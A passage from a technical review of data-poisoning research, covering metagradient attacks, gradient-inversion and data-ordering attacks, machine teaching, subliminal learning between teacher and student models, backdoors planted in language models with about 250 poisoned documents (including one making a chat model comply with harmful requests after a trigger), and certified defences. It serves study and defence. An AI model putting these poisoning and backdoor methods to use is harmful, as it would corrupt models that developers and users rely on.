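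A gradient is a good guide only if it stays similar over the distance of a step. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues choose a direction v in which to change the data and a small step h, and train three times, on z, z + hv and z + 2hv. With f(z) = φ(A(z)), the slope over the first step is Δ(z) = (f(z + hv) − f(z))/h. They define metasmoothness at z towards v as

S = |Δ(z + hv) − Δ(z)| / h,

the rate at which the slope changes. Despite the name, a low value means smooth.

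In the one-weight example, let f be the final weight for a run that starts at −0.001, and let h = 0.1. Pushes of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 lead to final weights of about −1, 1.01 and 1.02. The slope drops from about 20 between the first two pushes to about 0.1 between the last two, so S is about 200. The slope after the jump provides no information about the jump.

Values like 200 are hard to interpret and depend on φ, so Engstrom and colleagues mostly use a second measure based on the weights alone. For each weight i, they check whether it moves in the same direction in both steps, and then average:

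Ŝ = Σ dᵢ × (+1 if the directions agree, −1 if they don't) / Σ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the distance between the weight's values in the first and third runs. Here a high value means smooth, and the maximum is 1. If the three runs ended at unrelated weights, the score would average zero. Each weight's middle value would lie between the other two only a third of the time, but dᵢ would be larger in those cases, which exactly offsets the more frequent disagreements.

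The second measure ignores the size of each change. In the one-weight example, it gives a perfect score of 1 because the weight moves right both times, even though the weight jumps between valleys. This is less of a problem with millions of weights, because a small shift after a jump would match the jump's direction for only about half of them, and the score would be close to zero.

Engstrom and colleagues measured this score for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to 1,000 training images. Standard setups scored poorly. Widening the network, scaling down its final output and moving batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network) to before each nonlinearity all improved the score. The smooth setup for the poisoning experiment also averaged neighbouring values where the standard one took their maximum. The smoothest setups were nearly as accurate as the most accurate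 ones. Metagradients raised the validation loss much more on setups with high scores.

### Poisoning 1,000 images

In the poisoning experiment, the victim trained a ResNet-9 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker could replace 1,000 of them. That is 2.5% of the training set, or ε ≈ 0.026. The attacker started with the original 1,000 images and repeated four steps:

1. Train a new network from random weights on a reshuffled training set that includes the current poison.
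2. Measure its loss on a batch of separate validation images.
3. Compute the metagradient with REPLAY.
4. Move every poisoned pixel and label a small step in the direction that raises that loss, keeping pixel values and labels within their valid ranges.

Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on the clean data. Gradient Canceling, the baseline, lowered accuracy by less than one point.

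This baseline result is far below the 13.7 points that Lu and colleagues reported for Gradient Canceling on a ResNet-18 at ε = 0.03. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to requiring valid pixel values in every poisoned image. That fits the MNIST results, where clipping removed about half of the damage, and suggests that Gradient Canceling depends even more on invalid pixel values on CIFAR-10. But the networks also differed, and here the attacker replaced images instead of adding them. The comparison with Gradient Canceling may also favour metagradients, because the metagradient attacker could change labels, including to mixtures of several classes, whereas Lu and colleagues' attacker kept them fixed. Still, metagradients' lead of more than 13 points is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

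A real attacker can't make the victim use a smooth training setup, so Engstrom and colleagues also tested the finished poison on a victim using the corresponding standard setup. The victim's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, which means about 70% of the damage carried over. Smoothness thus mattered more for finding the poison than for its effect, and an attacker can make poison on a smooth stand-in for the victim's network. The standard setup closely resembled the smooth one, so this test doesn't show how the poison would affect an unrelated architecture.

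The attack doesn't need the victim's seed either. Each metagradient is computed on one fixed run, and the next on a run with new starting weights and a new batch order, so poison that worked for only one seed would lose its effect in the next round. However, the attacker did know the architecture, the training settings and the other 39,000 images.

Engstrom and colleagues also used metagradients to select useful training data for models with up to two billion weights, but in those experiments they differentiated only the last part of training. When choosing data for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they measured the effect of adding examples at step 2,800 of 3,125. The evidence that an attacker can plan a whole run therefore comes from a small image classifier.

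### Aiming for weights instead of damage

Engstrom and colleagues require only that φ be differentiable with respect to the weights. An attacker could therefore use

φ(w) = ½‖w − w*‖²,

the squared distance to the target, which Mei and Zhu had used for convex learners. The backward calculation would start from ŵ − w* instead of the gradient of the validation loss, and the rest of the algorithm would stay the same. This objective scores the endpoint of training itself, so the attacker would no longer need a low loss or a zero gradient at the target as a stand-in.

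Forecast errors would matter more to an attacker with a target than to one who only wants to do damage. Suppose an attacker wants the averaging victim, who starts at 0, to end at 1, but simulates only ten training steps. Those steps capture 89% of the effect, so the attacker places the ten points at about 12.3 instead of 11, and a victim who trains to the end reaches 1.12. This mistake wouldn't hurt an attacker who just wanted a large estimate, because a rough forecast can be enough to move the estimate in the right direction. Hitting a target also requires moving it the right distance.

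Random seeds would also become a much harder problem. Poison that lowers accuracy for one seed can do so for another, which is why averaging over runs works. The same does not hold for distance to w*, because standard random initialisation and SGD treat all the neurons in a hidden layer alike. Whatever the training data, a run is as likely to end near w* as near any copy of w* with its neurons reordered. With 100 distinct hidden neurons, the victim therefore has at most about a 1 in 10¹⁵⁸ chance of ending closer to w* than to every other copy, whatever the poison and however good the metagradient.

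An attacker who doesn't know the random seed would have to match the trained network's neurons to the target's before measuring the distance between their weights, or settle for a network that makes the same predictions as the target.

If the attacker knows the seed, this symmetry is no longer an obstacle, but having too few poisoned images can be. A thousand CIFAR-10 images have 3,072,000 pixel values, and their labels add 9,000 free numbers. If training is smooth and the seed is fixed, the endpoints the attacker can produce form a set with at most 3,081,000 dimensions. In a network with more weights than that, this set has zero volume. An attacker who picks the target without regard to this set, for instance by overwriting weights, will almost certainly pick weights that no set of 1,000 poisoned images can produce exactly. The attacker may still get close, and more images add dimensions,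 but quantities that training conserves can keep some targets out of reach however many images are used.

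## How much more control would reach a chosen network?

An attacker who prepares all the poison in advance has to predict how training will respond to it. An attacker who can watch training and act at every step has a much easier task, and the easiest version skips the data and sends gradients directly. This is possible in federated learning, where many participants compute gradients on their own data and a central server averages them into each update. Suppose the attacker supplies a share λ of the average, knows the current weights w, and expects an average gradient g from everyone else. Reporting the vector

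p = (w − w*)/(αλ) − ((1 − λ)/λ) × g

makes the next update land exactly on the target w*. The shape of the loss, the starting weights and the conserved quantities make no difference. If the server accepts any vector, choosing the network is trivial.

### Turning a gradient into images

Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how much of this power remains when the attacker has to send images instead. Their attacker sees the network's weights before every training step and adds new images to every batch. The clean images in the batch stay hidden, but the attacker has similar ones. Each step works as follows:

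1. Compute the average gradient of the similar clean images at the current weights.
2. Choose a harmful gradient, such as one that makes the combined update raise the loss.
3. Adjust the pixels of some poisoned images until their gradient resembles the harmful one, moving any out-of-range pixel back to the nearest permitted value.
4. Add these images to the batch.

The third step comes from privacy attacks, which reconstruct a private image from the gradient it produced. These attacks always have a solution, because a real image produced the gradient, but a gradient that a poisoning attacker makes up may not match any image.

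The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows how severe this limit can be. The gradient of any example (x, y) is (abx − y)x × (b, a), so the attacker controls its length and sign but not the line it lies on. Therefore, even an attacker who sees every step and chooses all the data can't take the network from (0.1, 0.1) to (2, 0.5).

Bouaziz and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights, using CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 pixel values each. The dimension count used for metagradients implies that matching an arbitrary gradient exactly in a single step would take at least 521 of these images. Sending new images at every step eases this limit, because the poison from a whole run can have far more pixel values than the network has weights, but it does not guarantee that images that would produce the chosen network exist.

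The most effective harmful gradient was the average clean gradient with each weight's value shifted by a multiple of how much that value varies across clean gradients. When poisoned images with valid pixel values made up 1% of each batch, this attack made three of four runs diverge under plain SGD. At the same budget, the attack that tried to reverse the clean gradient slowed training only slightly. When the attacker could send the gradients directly as vectors, both attacks cut accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level, so having to use images limited the attacker a lot.

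The optimiser also mattered. Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which makes a sudden blow-up harder to cause. Against Adam, poison making up 20% of each batch lowered the network's best validation accuracy from 67.1% to about 62%, although training took 17 to 34 epochs to reach that accuracy instead of four. The attack also weakened when the images had to stay close to real ones.

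All of these attacks were designed to cause damage. Making a run diverge is much easier than steering it, because a large enough push in any of many directions is sufficient. An attacker with a target could use the vector p in step 2 and could correct some of the error from each step in the next, which isn't possible with poison fixed in advance. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test this.

### When data can do whatever gradients can

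For some convex models, an attacker loses nothing by sending data instead of gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove this for a form of federated learning in which each user has a personal model and the server keeps one global model. Training minimises

(sum of the users' own losses) + μ × (sum of squared distances from the global model to each personal model),

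where μ sets how strongly the models pull on one another. Their theorem covers any target for the global model. If an attacker can drive the global model there by sending gradients that settle down to a fixed vector, then some dataset from that attacker brings the global model as close to the target as desired, and the reverse also holds.

The proof turns the gradients into data in two stages. Let g be the vector that the attacker's gradients converge to. A personal model at w* − g/(2μ) would contribute exactly that gradient to the global model. The attacker then labels a large dataset with this personal model, so that honest training on it reproduces the model.

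Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 0, and an attacker wants the global model to be 1. The global model is the average of all 11 personal models, so the attacker submits data that produce a personal model of 11. This works because the server gives each personal model equal weight, however extreme it is, as in the earlier averaging example with data points instead of users.

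The theorem assumes convex losses and a constant learning rate. It also assumes that any user who supplies enough data labelled by some model will end up with a personal model close to it. Linear and logistic regression meet this last condition under mild assumptions about the inputs. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the dataset, so the user may need a great deal of data. For linear regression, though, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single point is enough if its values can grow with the number of users.

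Another experiment used a linear classifier on MNIST. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the global model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The attack succeeded with 2,000 poisoned images, a ratio of ε = 0.033. Those images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack using valid values needed significantly more images. The gradient attack failed when the server penalised plain distances instead of squared ones, which caps any one user's influence.

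The theorem generally doesn't cover deep networks. A network's neurons can be reordered without changing its outputs, so no amount of data labelled by the network can single out one set of weights. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the theory still applies if the victim freezes every layer except the last. The attacker then needs images that produce chosen features, and Lu and colleagues' attack on frozen networks lost most of its effect at this step.

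### Controlling the order of the data

An attacker who compromises the software that feeds data to the training program may be able to change the order of the examples without adding or altering any. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, explain what this can achieve by expanding one epoch of SGD in powers of the learning rate:

final weights = start − α × (sum of all batch gradients at the start) + α² × (a term that depends on the order) + higher-order terms.

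The sum in the first-order term is the same in any order, so order matters little if the learning rate is small enough. Suppose the averaging victim starts at 0 and is trained on fifty values of −1 followed by fifty values of 1, one per step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate ends almost exactly at 1, because the later values overwrite the earlier ones. With a learning rate of 0.001, it ends at about 0.009. No order of these values can take the estimate beyond 1 in either case, but a single added point could. So even with a convex loss, an attacker who controls only the order cannot reach some targets that poisoned data can.

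In the experiments, the attacker had no access to the victim's network. Instead, the attacker trained a small stand-in network on the same data, ranked the examples by their loss on it, and used the ranking to reorder them. The table gives test accuracy for four ways of ordering the examples. AG News is a set of news articles labeled by topic.

| What the attacker rearranged | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
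|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| The order of whole batches | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples between batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

The table shows the best accuracy from each run. The image networks in the last row did best in the first epoch, before the attack began, and their accuracy afterwards was mostly close to chance. Rearranging whole batches was a much less robust attack. When the victim drew new batches every epoch, as is usual, it lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, according to an appendix by Shumailov and colleagues.

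In a stronger variant, the attacker also chooses which real examples appear. To plant a backdoor, the attacker computes the gradient of a poisoned batch, draws 300 random batches of real data, and gives the victim the one whose gradient is closest. When the attacker had full access to a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, this attack caused the network to assign the attacker's label to 91.0% of test images that carried a flag-like pattern. The rate was 99.7% after training on images with the pattern and 10.9% after ordinary training. With a different pattern, the attack reached 33.9%.

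Shumailov and colleagues conclude that such an attacker can introduce arbitrary behaviours if the gradient covariance matrix is non-singular, meaning that the gradients of real data vary in every direction. This condition fails for any network with more weights than training examples. VGG16, for example, has millions of weights, but the gradients of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can span at most 50,000 directions. The backdoor shows that an approximate match can be enough to teach a behaviour, but the argument doesn't establish that real data can steer a network of this size to chosen weights.

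### Choosing every example

Machine teaching has a version for learners that use SGD. In *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the teacher sees the learner's weights, knows the learning rate and picks the single example for each step. No clean data compete with the teacher's choices. One step changes the squared distance to the target by

α² × ‖∇ℓ‖² − 2α × (w − w*)·∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the chosen example at the current weights w. The teacher picks the example that makes this quantity as negative as possible. The first term penalises large gradients, which can overshoot, and the second rewards gradients that move the weights toward the target.

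For a linear model, the gradient of an example is its feature vector x times a number. The teacher can therefore choose an x that points along w − w*, and set its length and label so that the step goes straight toward the target. Liu, Dai and colleagues prove that if the teacher can invent examples, each step shrinks the distance to the target by at least a fixed factor for suitable losses, including the squared, logistic and hinge losses. The number of examples needed to get within a distance d of the target is then proportional to log(1/d). The guarantee applies to the weights at the end of an SGD run, from any known starting weights.

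The examples that do this need not fit the target. In the linear model with weights (1, 0), target (1, 5) and a learning rate of 0.1, the example x = (0, 1) with y = 50 moves the weights to exactly (1, 5) in one step, although its loss at the target is about 1,012. If the teacher repeated it, the second weight would overshoot to 9.5. To keep the weights at the target, the teacher has to switch to an example with zero gradient there, such as x = (0, 1) with y = 5.

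A weaker teacher, who can see the learner's outputs but not its weights, can't compute the term (w − w*)·∇ℓ. Liu, Dai and colleagues replace it with the loss difference, which is a valid lower bound for a convex loss:

(w − w*)·∇ℓ ≥ (loss at w) − (loss at w*).

Under a convex loss, a large loss difference guarantees that a small step on the example moves the learner toward the target. Without convexity, the step can move the learner away. For example, with the one-weight loss (w² − 1)², a current weight of w = 0.5 and a target of w* = −1, the loss difference is positive, about 0.56, but (w − w*)·∇ℓ is −2.25, so the step moves the weight away from the target. This is one reason why choosing poison by loss difference can work for a linear classifier but fail for a network.

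A teacher limited to a fixed pool of examples needs the pool to be varied enough. If every example has x₂ = 0, for instance, no choice of examples will change the second weight. Liu, Dai and colleagues' proofs cover only linear models. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they taught only the final fully connected layers of convolutional networks, and their evidence is that training was faster and accuracy was good.

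Choosing every example can still give a teacher much more control in a non-linear model. In the two-weight network, gradient flow from (0.1, 0.11) can never reach (2, 0.5), because it conserves the difference between the squared weights. Two very large steps can reach it, because they don't conserve that difference. With a learning rate of 0.1, the example x = 1, y ≈ −8.55 takes the weights to about (0.006, 0.024), and x = 1, y ≈ 818 then takes them to (2, 0.5). The teacher computed both labels to several digits, and a small error in either would make the weights miss the target.

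### Copying the target's own outputs

Another option is to let the target network label the data. In distillation, a student network learns to copy a teacher network's outputs. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that the student can also pick up traits of the teacher that aren't visible in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Suppose both networks started from weights w₀ and the teacher has since moved by a small amount δ. Let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. With a squared loss, the student's first step is αJᵀJδ, and

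(first step)·δ = α‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore has a positive component toward the teacher, whatever the inputs, unless the teacher's movement leaves the outputs on those inputs unchanged. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls this the one-step core of the theorem and stresses that the result is local. It doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with δ, especially once the teacher has moved far from the start.

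Movement with a positive component toward the target weights also doesn't guarantee reaching them. Suppose a linear student at (1, 0) is trained to copy a teacher at (1, 5) on the single input (1, 1). Training stops at (3.5, 2.5), where the student matches the teacher's output of 6 and the loss is zero. The distance to the teacher has fallen only from 5 to about 3.5. More varied inputs would close the gap.

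The standard demonstration uses MNIST. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes it, the teacher learns to classify digits but also has extra, untrained "ghost" outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to copy the ghost outputs on random noise. It still acquires some of the teacher's ability to classify digits, though its training includes no digits or labels. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studied this kind of set-up across 100 random seeds and attributes the effect to gradient alignment that lasts beyond the first step, which the theorem alone does not guarantee.

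The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because the student's outputs then no longer differ from the teacher's by Jδ. Suppose the teacher in the two-weight network has moved from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1). A student that starts at (0.1, 0.1) and copies the teacher's outputs also ends at (1, 1). A student that starts at (−0.1, −0.1) ends at (−1, −1), where it copies the outputs perfectly but is farther from the teacher's weights than when it started. Cloud and colleagues likewise found no transfer between independently initialised models.

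In later experiments on language models, a teacher with some preference, such as a liking for cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them can pick up the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued in August that the two models must share their starting weights for this to happen. But in October, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reported transfer between base models that did not share starting weights, data order or training text, and even between models of different sizes and architectures. Models of different sizes can't have the same weights, so a transferred preference is not evidence that the student approached the teacher's weights.

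Low training loss doesn't ensure transfer either. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that models trained with plain SGD reached a loss comparable to those trained with Adam but did not pick up the teacher's preference. Updating all the weights also did not produce transfer in three models of seven or eight billion weights, while low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small add-on to the weights, did with Adam. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that transfer is typically absent when all the weights can change. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which uses a stronger way of giving the teacher its preference, obtained transfer without Adam or low-rank adaptation, so these conditions make transfer more likely but are not necessary.

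The clean data is a poisoner's main obstacle. The target network perfectly fits examples labelled with its own outputs, so these examples, like the poisoned points at 1 in the averaging example, can't keep the weights at the target when the clean examples pull them away. Distillation avoids this problem because the teacher labels all the student's training data.

### Working backwards from known weights

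The last approach starts from trained weights and looks for data that would reproduce them. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to approximate undisclosed training data from a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They use gradients to select matching documents from a large collection of public text.

On AG News, a model trained on the selected text reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly selected text and 88% for the original model. For a language model fine-tuned on web documents, the selection lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the original. The method recovered about two-thirds of the gap on AG News and three-quarters on the web documents. These figures measure performance, which a model with quite different weights could match. The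 task is also easier than an attacker's in one respect, because the final weights came from real training, so some dataset must lead to them.

Exact recovery is possible in simpler models. Research on dataset distillation looks for a small synthetic dataset to replace a large one. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations* (Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi, 2026) reviews proofs that a few synthetic points can reproduce the exact solution of linear regression with a weight penalty. One proof needs as many points as there are input features, and one result for some kernel models needs as many points as the original dataset had. The paper's own theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent. It guarantees that the retrained network predicts well on new data, but not that it has the same weights as the original.

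The table compares these settings by what they give the attacker and what the attacker gets.

| Control | Knowledge | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gradient vector in an update | Current weights, learning rate, others' gradients | Chosen weights | Reached in one step if the server accepts any vector |
| New images in every batch (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Current weights, update rule, similar data | Damage | Three of four SGD runs diverged at 1% poison; the attack could not reduce a convolutional network to chance under Adam |
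| All of one user's data (Farhadkhani and colleagues) | Global model at each round, learning rate | Chosen weights | Proved for convex models, with no limit on the amount of data |
| Order of real examples (Shumailov and colleagues) | Losses of a stand-in network | Damage | Accuracy fell to near chance on images |
| Choice of real examples (Shumailov and colleagues) | Current weights | Backdoor | Up to 91.0% success |
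| Every example (Liu, Dai and colleagues) | Current weights, learning rate | Chosen weights | Proved for linear models; tested on the final layers of networks |
| The target's outputs as every label (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*) | Shared starting weights | The teacher's traits | First small step moves toward the teacher; no guarantee for the endpoint |
| Every example, from public text (Morris and colleagues) | Weights before and after training | Similar performance | 80% accuracy, against 88% for the original |

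## If the weights cannot be chosen, is training safe from poisoning?

Training is still not safe, because a poisoner who can't produce one chosen network may still produce another that does the same harm. In the linear model with clean weights (1, 0), the target (−1, 5) gets the sign wrong on every real input, as does every other pair with a negative first weight. Those pairs make up half of the plane of possible weights.

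Matching a target set of weights exactly means satisfying one equation for every weight in the network. Getting one CIFAR-10 image classified as a chosen wrong class means satisfying only nine inequalities, because that class just has to outscore the nine others. The weights that satisfy them fill a region with volume, and having too few poisoned images to reach an arbitrary point doesn't prevent an attacker from reaching some point in that region. The order of the neurons doesn't matter either, since reordered copies of a network do the same harm.

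### The same 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained the models from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

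Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise above 50 as a success.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model on its usual amount of data. The team tested only three document counts, so the minimum could still vary between 100 and 250 across model sizes. But it clearly did not grow in proportion to the clean data, which increased more than twentyfold.

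The linear model suggests why the amount of clean data might matter so little. Training on its clean points never changes the second weight. Suppose the attacker adds copies of x = (0, 1) with y = 5, each in a separate batch of b examples. Each such batch multiplies the second weight's distance from 5 by 1 − α/b. If α/b is 0.01, then 100 copies take the weight from 0 to about 3.2 and 250 copies take it to 4.6, whether the run also contains a thousand clean batches or a billion. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so clean documents may similarly do little to counteract a backdoor. The amount of clean data does matter for the averaging victim, because every clean point counteracts the poison.

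In a test that took less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-weight model from a checkpoint halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. When poison filled a large part of each batch, the attack needed more examples, perhaps because it requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, which the linear analogy predicts only if the victim also uses weight decay.

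The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The attacker wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These behaviours are narrow, and more complicated ones might need more documents. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. The result still shows that an attacker can add a behaviour without controlling the rest of the network.

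### Damage to the whole model depends on the share

An attacker who wants to make a language model worse at everything has to counteract the clean training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how a model's perplexity on clean text rises with λ, the poisoned share of the training data. In their training runs, the relative increase was roughly Cλᵃ, where the exponent a was not a whole number and drifted with training time and model size.

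Smooth models behave more simply. If a share λ of the averaging victim's data sits at 11 and the rest averages 0, the estimate is 11λ and the average loss on clean data rises by 121λ², so halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a is generally 2 whenever the loss is smooth enough and curves upward in every direction at the clean minimum. This is because poison moves the weights in proportion to λ, and the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that movement.

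To get other exponents, they study a regression in which rare, extreme values carry useful information and the victim clips values at a cutoff K. A higher cutoff preserves more information but gives each poisoned point more influence. Suppose the chance of a clean value above t falls as t^(−q). When there are many examples per feature, clipping causes an error proportional to K^(−(q−1)), and poison causes one proportional to λK. Setting these errors equal gives K ∝ λ^(−1/q), and squaring the error gives damage proportional to λ^(2−2/q).

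When examples are scarce, a single poisoned point can dominate the feature it lands on. A fraction of features proportional to λ then has a squared error of about K², while clipping adds an error of about K^(−q). Balancing these two errors gives damage proportional to λ^(q/(q+2)). For q = 2, the exponent is ½, compared with 1 in the first case, so removing 99% of the poison removes only 90% of the damage instead of 99%.

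The step from this regression to language models is speculative. Halder and colleagues argue that a limited training run acts like the cutoff, because the model learns little along directions in which the loss curves only weakly. Their theory predicts that the exponent starts near 1 and falls toward 0 during training in smaller models, and rises to a value between 1 and 2 in larger ones. This assumes that the poison's effects build up in a particular way and that real runs are about as long as the theory requires. They also warn that the law may not hold for very small shares, so it can't be used to estimate how much 250 documents would damage a large model's general quality.

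The theory also does not predict whether a backdoor will work. A developer who checks only perplexity on clean text could miss one, because that text wouldn't contain the trigger.

### Some images are much easier to poison than others

An attacker who doesn't need to cause a specific error can look for an easy one. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10, trying all nine wrong labels for each image and training eight victim models per attempt. The attack succeeded 78.9% of the time on average, but it succeeded every time for 58.7% of the image-and-label pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17.4% of them.

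They predict these differences from the same single gradient step that gave them target weights for the reachability threshold τ. If w stands for the clean weights and g for the gradient of the loss on the test image with the wrong label, the poisoning distance is

the smallest η > 0 for which the weights w − ηg give the image the wrong label.

A program can find it by doubling η until the label changes and then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the change. This takes about a second for all nine labels.

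Despite its name, the poisoning distance is a step size. The weights move a distance of η‖g‖, which can rank images differently. In two-class logistic regression, for example, the weights must move by 1 to flip the label of an image with features of length 1 and a score of 1. They must move just as far for an image with features of length 2 and a score of 2. But the poisoning distance is 1.37 for the first image and 0.57 for the second.

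As with τ, Xu and colleagues compared the hardest and easiest wrong labels for each true class. The harder label had the larger average poisoning distance in eight of the ten classes, all but cats and horses. For airplanes, the average was 0.119 for a label with a 57% success rate and 0.105 for one with a 74% success rate. Distances for individual images typically varied by 0.03 or more around these averages, so the measure is more useful for comparing groups of images than for judging a single image.

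A cruder measure is how often clean networks classify the image correctly during training, regardless of the wrong label. Xu and colleagues call this ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), and for CIFAR-10 they average it over 40 epochs and 100 random starts. Images with high EPA should be hard to poison.

| Attack | Success on high-EPA images | Success on low-EPA images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 airplanes | 47.3% | 93.8% |
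| Bullseye polytope, CIFAR-10, only the last layer trained | 49.8% | 94.7% |
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10, only the last layer trained | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Gradient matching, TinyImageNet, one pair of classes | 65.6% | 25.0% |

The first row may exaggerate the effect because clean networks often misclassify low-EPA images, sometimes with the label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues removed such cases before testing the poisoning distance but don't mention removing them here. The second and third rows are more convincing because every clean network classified those images correctly at the end of training.

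All four rows compare extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen airplane images, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, but −0.51 for bullseye polytope. On TinyImageNet the order reversed, which Xu and colleagues attribute to networks that had learned too little from 500 images per class.

Although the weights w − ηg are a kind of target, nobody tries to steer training to them. A victim that starts from new random weights will almost certainly end up far from both w and w − ηg, if only because its neurons will be in a different order. But how close the image lies to a decision boundary does carry over between runs. If several independently trained networks each need only a small change to mislabel an image, the next one probably does too. The weights w − ηg are therefore useful for predicting whether an attack will succeed, even though an attack has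 no realistic hope of steering training to them. Xu and colleagues distinguish their method from model-targeted attacks in the same way.

The easy images matter most to anyone defending a model, because an attacker can choose them. Attacks that rarely succeed on the hard images may still succeed on the others, and a low success rate with today's attacks is little evidence that better ones would fail.

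### Bounding every network that training could return

A guarantee has to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. One way to get such a guarantee is to find a region that contains M(D′), the weights that training returns, for every dataset D′ that the attacker could produce. If every network in that region classifies an image correctly, no permitted poisoning can cause that image to be misclassified. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) call such a method sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it certifies everything true. A method that uses too large a region is still sound, but it isn't complete.

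Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a lower and an upper bound on every weight and update both during training:

1. Set both bounds to the known starting weights.
2. For each example in the next batch, bound its gradient over all weights between the current bounds.
3. Add the largest effect that n poisoned examples in this batch could have, choosing the worst n separately for each weight.
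4. Subtract the learning rate times the largest possible gradient from each lower bound, and the learning rate times the smallest from each upper bound.
5. Repeat for every batch in the run.

This takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the bounds can become very loose. Suppose an attacker can place the mean of the averaging victim's data anywhere from 0 to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at 0, the estimate after ten steps can actually be anywhere from 0 to 0.89. The interval method calculates the gradient's range as if the weight in the gradient could differ from the weight being updated, so the width W of its interval becomes 1.2W + 0.2 at each step. The width reaches 5.2 after ten steps and about 56,000 after 60, which makes the guarantee useless, though still valid. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer epochs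 than usual.

Their experiments mostly involve small networks or the last layers of larger ones. In one, they fine-tuned the final part of a small network for retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images, of which 3,000 came from a possibly poisoned class. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning as long as no more than about 600 of those 3,000 labels could be wrong. They also fine-tuned the fully connected layers of PilotNet, a network that predicts steering angles, allowing small changes to as many as 300 labels per batch. Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees than interval bounds in every comparison on MNIST, but required training 3,000 models.

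Even exact bounds on each weight can include networks that no data could produce. Suppose the two-weight network starts with a and b both at 0.1, and poisoning can take each weight anywhere from 0 to 2. These bounds include (2, 0.5), although the two weights always stay equal. The 2025 framework by Sosnin and colleagues can also bound combinations of weights. Here, bounding a − b would give exactly 0, which rules out (2, 0.5). To do this, they describe a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether the attacker changes a given example. It avoids the looseness of intervals but takes far more computation.

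### Exact answers for very small models

In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues expressed the poisoning, every training step and the final test as a single mixed-integer program. Any solution the solver finds is an actual attack, and the solver also maintains an upper limit on the harm any attack could do. If the harm from the best attack found equals that limit, no attack can do worse.

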